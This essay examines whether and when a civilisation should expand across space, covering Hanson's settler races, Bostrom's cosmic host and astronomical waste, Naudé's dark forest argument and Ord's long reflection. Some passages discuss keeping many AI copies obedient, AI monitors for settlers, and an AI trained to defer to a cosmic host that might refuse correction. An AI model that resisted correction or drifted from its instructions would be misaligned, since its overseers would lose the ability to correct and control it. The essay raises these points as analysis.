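Suppose a colony takes 100 years to build enough seeds for one to survive a 20-year journey of 10 light years. Its lineage moves 10 light years every 120 years. A second lineage sets aside half of its resources for later civilisations and therefore needs 10 more years at each stop. Crossing the Milky Way takes the first lineage 1.2 million years and the second 1.3 million. The first would already have reached all the stars that the second had hoped to protect.

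Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the thick trunks. Settlers at the front want resources that support rapid growth, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to build. Settlers might never collect most of a star's light, because the equipment would take too long to recover the resources spent building it. A new civilisation could then evolve on an overlooked planet, surrounded by unused starlight and gas but with the easiest materials to use already gone. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of settlers might come later for what the first wave left.

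On this model, a promise is likely to survive at the front only if keeping it takes very little time. Leaving half the asteroids alone would cause a long delay. Sparing a planet with oceans and animals might cause little delay, since asteroids are easier to mine and launch from. Giving up territory that the front had already passed would not slow it at all.

The model also assumes that colonies have varied or changeable values, act independently and compete for a long time. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay that way for long. *Space races* notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops and go through many generations, while craft that fly straight to distant galaxies go through only a few, so selection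 has less opportunity to change them. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) himself made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

An AI's designers could use that era to give every craft the same instructions before the first launch. Each copy could then check itself against a stored original, but the number of copies would make lasting obedience hard to guarantee. In a blog post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson warns that a single lasting failure, in which some descendants begin to expand aggressively, could undo every other success. Suppose that a million colonies have promised restraint, and that each has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ per million years of breaking the promise for good. The chance that all of them keep it for 500 million years is

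$$e^{-10^6\times 500\times\varepsilon}$$

For this to be even 50 percent, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 1.4 in a billion. A shared flaw would be worse, since every colony might fail at once. The instructions would also need interpretation, and two perfect copies could disagree about whether a tool-using animal was a newcomer, or whether a disaster justified borrowing from the trust.

Neighbours could correct some of these failures. An article in Nautilus illustrates the problem of slow enforcement with police who take three weeks to respond to a robbery. Help from Earth might take billions of years, but a colony a few light years away could respond within decades. Enforcement by neighbours works best deep inside settled territory, where a rule-breaker has neighbours on every side. At the frontier, a rule-breaker can escape into unsettled space and gain resources from every star it reaches.

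If breaking the rules at the front is so hard to prevent, the first civilisation might prefer not to send settlers. Hanson expects a future world government to consider banning interstellar colonies for this reason. A ban would leave the region open to newcomers, but also to hostile expanders.

### Expanding to forestall or to rescue

If one civilisation in four expands, one of them will probably take everything in the imagined region within a few billion years, and it might fill the region with suffering. A well-meaning AI that arrived first could prevent this, much as Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes" would stop breakaway groups from spreading.

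Some planets may already have inhabitants that suffer. A reserve that protected such a planet for 500 million years would leave its animals to starve and eat one another throughout. Someone who thinks that suffering matters wherever it occurs has a reason to intervene, and a stronger one if a civilisation is torturing its own members.

Conquerors have often claimed to be rescuers. In the 1880s King Leopold II of Belgium presented his takeover of the Congo as a campaign against the slave trade. His regime then forced the Congolese to gather rubber, and millions of people died. The argument for forestalling others is even easier to abuse, because it requires no actual victims, only a prediction that somebody else will behave worse. Visitors to Earth 500 million years ago might have foreseen our wars and factory farms and sterilised the planet as a precaution. If two civilisations both reason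 this way, each has grounds to attack first. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), this kind of conflict is why Torres wants to delay expansion.

Preventing a bad expansion does not require using a whole region. If stars are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, a small guard post at each might be enough, leaving nearly all the resources for later civilisations. The guards could still become rulers, because anyone able to stop a cruel expansion could also stop a kind one. A rule against acting on species that have done nothing yet would help.

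Even a rescue from real cruelty would be hard to carry out well. If the victims lived 1,000 light years away, news of their suffering would be 1,000 years old when it reached the rescuers, who would need at least another 1,000 years to get there. By then the victims might have freed themselves or died out.

### What if somebody older already sets the rules?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in a draft paper that Earth may be the newcomer. The paper is about what he calls the *cosmic host*, whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. They could be ancient civilisations, superintelligent AIs, people running a computer simulation we live in, or gods.

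Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several ways for one to exist. If we live in a simulation, somebody runs it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply other universes, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses with many observers. He considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any other civilisations, and he does not claim that the host is nearby.

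Beings that cannot reach us might still influence us. They could predict how we will behave and, in places they control, treat things we care about accordingly. Our AI might also meet them later. Bostrom therefore thinks we may have selfish reasons to respect their norms. He also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. These beings may also be better judges of morality than we are, since they know far more about almost everything else.

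Bostrom recommends humility, and wants us to build superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen". Such an AI would cooperate widely, respect the preferences of others and use only a permitted portion of its resources for its own purposes. It would help if limited resources could satisfy its goals. We could also keep options for using resources open until we knew more about what the host wanted, which gives the first civilisation another reason to leave reserves. Bostrom allows that a good citizen might help to end others' conflicts, but warns that clumsy meddling can make them worse.

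*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, questions nearly every step of the argument. The argument requires advanced civilisations to be rational, coordinate over vast distances and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. It also requires that those preferences bind us and that an AI could discover them. If one civilisation imposed its will on weaker ones, that would be domination rather than a shared norm, and we might have reason to obey but no moral duty to. Civilisations might also be unable to check one another's promises except where their territories met.

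The hardest problem is that nobody knows what the norms are. The essay proposes a few that cooperative civilisations might accept, including giving weight to everyone who can suffer and avoiding irreversible acts. Those norms would favour reserves, but a host descended from the winners of Hanson's race might want every useful star settled quickly. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), by a religious transhumanist, welcomes Bostrom's idea and argues that it makes no sense to trust in a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Even someone who accepts that argument would not know from it what the host wants.

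Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand cosmic norms better than people do. But an AI trained to defer to the host might refuse correction, just as an AI that works out its own morality might. And because its makers don't know what the host wants, they could not check whether the AI had understood those wishes.

Even if a distant host exists, Earth could still be the first to expand in our past light cone. If the host had no access to the galaxies within our reach, people and their AI would still determine what happened there, and we would lose only the claim to be the highest authority on what those galaxies are for. If we live in a simulation, our position would be much weaker, because whoever runs it could end our expansion at any time.

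There may also be no host yet. If so, an expansion from Earth would be the closest thing to a host for civilisations that evolved later within its territory. They would know as little about its rules as we know about a cosmic host's, so it would be hard to justify blaming them for breaking rules that had never been explained to them.

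## Should being first make us hurry or wait?

If nobody else has claimed the galaxies within our reach, their stars are burning without benefiting anyone. About three galaxies also move out of our reach every year. Both look like reasons to leave soon, but an expansion would be hard to undo, which is a reason to prepare it carefully.

### The price of a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives we lose by delaying expansion into space. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, and noted that the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else would reach parts of it first. The supercluster has about $10^{13}$ stars. Suppose a computer built around each star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$. The supercluster could then support $10^{38}$ minds at once. If each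 lives for a century, every century of delay means $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or about $10^{29}$ per second.

For readers who doubt that software can be a person, Bostrom also estimates the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. It is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that safety should come before speed, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of an expansion by years or decades at most. A delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He calculates that lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined that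 phrase for the cost of a late expansion, but many writers now use it for the cost of a failed one.

### What if neighbours are coming too?

Bostrom's comparison assumes that galaxies will stay unoccupied until we reach them. If other civilisations are expanding, they will take some of those galaxies while we delay.

Suppose that we and a neighbour set out at the same time and speed $v$, and would meet after time $T$. Each side would then have covered a distance $vT$. If we leave $d$ years late, the neighbour covers an extra $vd$ before we start, and the two sides split the remaining gap evenly. The border moves towards us by $vd/2$, so our territory's radius shrinks by the fraction $d/2T$. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so with neighbours on all sides we lose about three times that fraction of our volume:

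$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx 3\times\frac{d}{2T}=1.5\,\frac{d}{T}$$

If we delay by 1,000 years and the meeting comes after a billion, the loss is 1.5 parts in a million. If a bad outcome is worth nothing, waiting is better when it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than that proportion, for example from 50 percent to above 50.000075 percent. Hanson and colleagues expect a meeting in 200 million to 2 billion years, which would make the loss 7.5 parts in a million for the earliest meeting and 0.75 for the latest.

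Without neighbours, we would lose only 0.2 parts in a million from the same delay, because some galaxies would become unreachable. The two losses can't be added together, because a neighbour a billion years away would stop us long before we reached the edge of the reachable universe.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Equal speeds.** If neighbours are much faster than we are, the factor of 1.5 rises, but never above 3.
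- **A round territory.** If it were a cube with a neighbour behind each face, the factor would be about 1.9, because the corners lie further away and the border there moves more.
- **Permanent borders.** Anders Sandberg makes this assumption in *Space races*. He argues that owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader with a net loss.
- **No gain in speed.** Waiting might allow us to build faster craft. By Sandberg's calculation, over a billion light years it is worth waiting a year to gain a billionth of the speed of light. A thousand years of research would pay for itself by adding a millionth.

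The formula still works if the neighbour has a head start, as long as $T$ runs from our own launch to the meeting. If the neighbour's front is nearly here, $T$ would be very short, and we might not see the front coming. But if a front is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next billion years, the chance that it arrives during a 1,000-year wait is one in a million.

Our neighbours would get the volume we lose by waiting. If they use it as well as we would, the universe as a whole loses almost nothing. If they create as much suffering there as we would have created happiness, the loss doubles to three parts in a million.

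### Which moral views accept the trade?

Bostrom's argument works for anyone who thinks that good lives keep adding value however many there are, and that it doesn't matter when someone lives. They may value friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure. They may also think that variety matters and that each further life adds less of it, as long as some other part of the value keeps growing with the number of lives.

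The table shows how long a delay would be worth accepting to raise the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent.

| What counts | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| All future lives, with no neighbours and only the loss of reachable galaxies considered | About 100 million years |
| All future lives, with neighbours we would meet in a billion years | About 13 million years |
| All future lives, with value discounted by 1 percent a year | About 2 years |
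| Only people alive now | About 10 months |

Discounting matters so much because at 1 percent a year, a delay of 70 years halves the value of everything that follows.

The last row uses figures from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people if only those already alive count. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch at once or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent:

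$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient may wait for a better surgeon, but not for long. In most of the cases he models, the best delay is at most a few years. He favours moving quickly towards a very capable AI, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

In the preface to a web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom says he also meant to study the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but set that aside. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

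Even if Bostrom's calculation is right, it is a reason to build AI soon rather than to launch probes soon, because curing old age does not require expanding to other galaxies. People who accept his reasoning could use AI for medicine and leave the decision about expansion to a later century.

Others think we would lose nothing by waiting. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* reports that Torres calls every second of delayed colonisation "immensely desirable". Torres expects endless war, while Bostrom assumes that lives in an expanding civilisation would be worth living.

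### Naudé's case for speed

The economist Wim Naudé fears that an extraterrestrial AI will reach us before we can defend ourselves. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a discussion paper for the IZA institute in Bonn, he argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be artificial, and gives two reasons why it would be dangerous.

His first reason is the *dark forest hypothesis*, named after a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It holds that civilisations stay silent, like hunters in a dark forest, because any that reveals its position may be destroyed. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one might suddenly become powerful through technological progress.

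Naudé presents this as a game in which Earth can broadcast or stay silent. If Earth broadcasts, a hidden civilisation can reply, ignore the signal or attack. An attack gives Earth a payoff of −1 and the attacker a small gain $g$, because it removes a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both. If Earth broadcasts, the hidden civilisation therefore always does best by attacking, so Earth does best by staying silent.

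These payoffs build in the conclusion, since they make peaceful contact worthless and attacks free. Naudé mentions that an attack might give away the attacker's own position, but the game leaves this out. If an attack has a chance $k$ of alerting a third civilisation that then destroys the attacker, its value becomes

$$g-k$$

If the gain is 0.01, a 2 percent chance of exposure is enough to make the attack a mistake. Naudé also acknowledges that fear and conquest may be human habits, and that advanced AIs might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another.

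His second reason is what he calls the *galactic colonisation imperative*. Resources on any planet run out, natural selection may favour civilisations that spread, and those that stay at home may find that others have taken everything around them. A civilisation might therefore take Earth before we can leave it. Naudé also quotes Bostrom's figure of $10^{38}$ lives lost per century as a moral reason to expand, but leaves out Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed.

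He recommends faster AI development and continued economic growth, so that we can detect and resist such a civilisation and eventually expand ourselves. He argues that another civilisation's AI may eventually kill us, and that we have at least some chance of surviving if we have advanced AI of our own. The Daily Maverick opinion article *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024) likewise warned that halting AI might leave humanity defenceless.

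Naudé's own timetable gives little reason to hurry, since he cites Hanson's estimate that we would meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If faster development let us start expanding ten years earlier, we would gain three parts in 100 million more territory. For defence, the ten years would matter only if the others arrived within them, and the chance of that is about two in 100 million. If hurrying raised the risk of losing control of our own AI by even one in a million, the expected loss would be far greater than the gain.

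Hostile civilisations hiding nearby could be a reason to hurry, because they could attack at any time. If they exist, we are not the first powerful civilisation in our region. Suppose that AI would protect us completely, and that hurrying brought it ten years closer but added one percentage point to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Hurrying would then make sense only if the chance of an attack was above 0.1 percent a year. We have been sending out radio signals for little more than a century, so our survival is only weak evidence against a chance that high.

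Earth's air has contained oxygen for over two billion years, and a civilisation that destroys potential rivals could have detected it with a good telescope long before radio was invented. Killing microbes early would be safer for such a civilisation than waiting for their descendants to build weapons. It might still wait until it detected broadcasts, but by its own reasoning that would be a needless risk.

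Naudé also suggests keeping radio silence and not looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation. That advice fits badly with his call to expand, since launching craft to other stars and taking planets apart for energy would be hard to hide.

### A long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that once humanity has made itself reasonably safe, it should take time to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the *long reflection*. People could use it to find out which machines can suffer, how to divide the galaxies fairly and what to leave for later civilisations.

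Such a wait would lose us very little of the universe, but life on Earth may be too dangerous for it. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each century, waiting 1,000 years would carry a 1 percent risk of extinction. That is nearly 7,000 times the loss of territory to neighbours. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a simple model by Binder, in which the best time to launch a superintelligence is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background danger. The same rule suits an expansion, and it supports Ord's sequence of safety first and then a long reflection.

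People could also be as divided after 1,000 years of debate as they were before, or a ruler could use the pause to silence everyone who disagreed. But waiting would lose so little territory that the debate would not need to achieve much to justify the wait. Even a one in a thousand chance of preventing a mistake that would ruin a hundredth of the future would be worth about ten parts in a million of the future, several times what the neighbours would take.

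### Catastrophes that spread from star to star

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doctoral student JordanStone (2025) thinks that leaving too early could destroy everything we settle. The post lists disasters that might start in one place and spread everywhere. Self-copying machines could destroy every civilisation they found. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance, could convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Vacuum decay, a collapse of space itself into a more stable state, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

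Each new settlement is another place where somebody could cause such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. Even if the chance at any one settlement is tiny, with enough settlements and enough time, one of them almost certainly will. JordanStone therefore wants to ban interstellar travel until a system of government exists that can travel with the settlers, watch everything dangerous they do and stop it. Such a system would need almost godlike knowledge and power, which JordanStone concedes sounds authoritarian.

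Ord replied with a simple model. Suppose each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation, and a one in a million chance of destroying everybody's. Survivors can resettle a ruined planet. With a small number of planets $n$, the chance of losing everything in a century is about

$$0.1^n+\frac{n}{10^6}$$

The risk per century is 10 percent with one planet and 1 percent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and the risk reaches 63 percent with a million planets.

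The model supports limiting expansion better than staying at home. With these numbers, a thousand planets have a total risk of 0.1 percent, a hundredth of the risk on a single planet. The total exceeds the single-planet risk only when there are more than about 100,000 settlements. Ord also suggests settlements that could not start a catastrophe, such as robotic power stations, low-technology societies, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside.

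Finnveden doubts that self-copying machines, a hostile AI or aliens would destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy, though he says he knows little about most of the exotic physics on the list. He thinks defenders in space probably have the advantage, because an attacker has to concentrate energy on a small, distant target that can keep moving unpredictably. A laser beam fired from ten light years away arrives ten years later, when the target may have moved. Another reader suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law.

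Finnveden also worries about vacuum decay. No defence would work against it, so a lot depends on whether anybody could trigger it. JordanStone puts the chance that it is possible at 50 percent, and argues that sufficiently advanced technology could cause anything physics allows. Finnveden answers that physics can also describe a black hole heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, but nobody could build one.

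If vacuum decay can be triggered, restraint on Earth would stop only us from triggering it. JordanStone accepts that an alien civilisation could destroy us too, and adds that once we had a reliable system of government, we should probably spread as fast as possible to keep dangerous civilisations from emerging unsupervised. Waiting would therefore lead to rapid expansion, and to a kind of control over new civilisations that would need a very good justification.

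### Can everybody on Earth wait?

The delay formula applies to distant neighbours. For rivals on the same planet, $T$ is practically zero, and a side that holds back could lose everything. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* warns that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm has a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and guesses that this is only 10 to 35 years away.

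Sandberg finds that rivals who can see each other's preparations have less reason to rush than one might expect. Both sides gain by waiting for better technology, and the side with more resources can reach every target first by sending faster craft. That would leave the weaker side with nothing, which gives it a reason to launch early and in secret.

A faster craft can sometimes make up for a later launch. If a rival left 1,000 years before us at 1 percent of the speed of light, it would be ten light years away when we launched, and a craft travelling at half the speed of light would catch up in about 20 years. If the rival had left at half the speed of light, even a craft travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would need about 1,000 years to catch up.

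The rival could also use its lead to gather resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer side controls 80 percent of the solar system's resources and flies directly to a target 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. The poorer side has craft that are a third slower, but it first collects material from nearby stars and uses that material to launch much faster craft, which arrive after 214 years. A group that secretly took a few neighbouring stars could therefore beat a much richer one that stayed at home to think.

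A long reflection would thus need inspections and a credible promise that the weaker side will get a share, because a side that expects to gain nothing by waiting has little to lose by leaving. Those who wait could still send telescopes and scientific probes that cannot copy themselves, and could prepare the means to overtake anyone who broke the agreement. Sandberg adds that any common rules must be in place before settlers are too far apart to enforce them.
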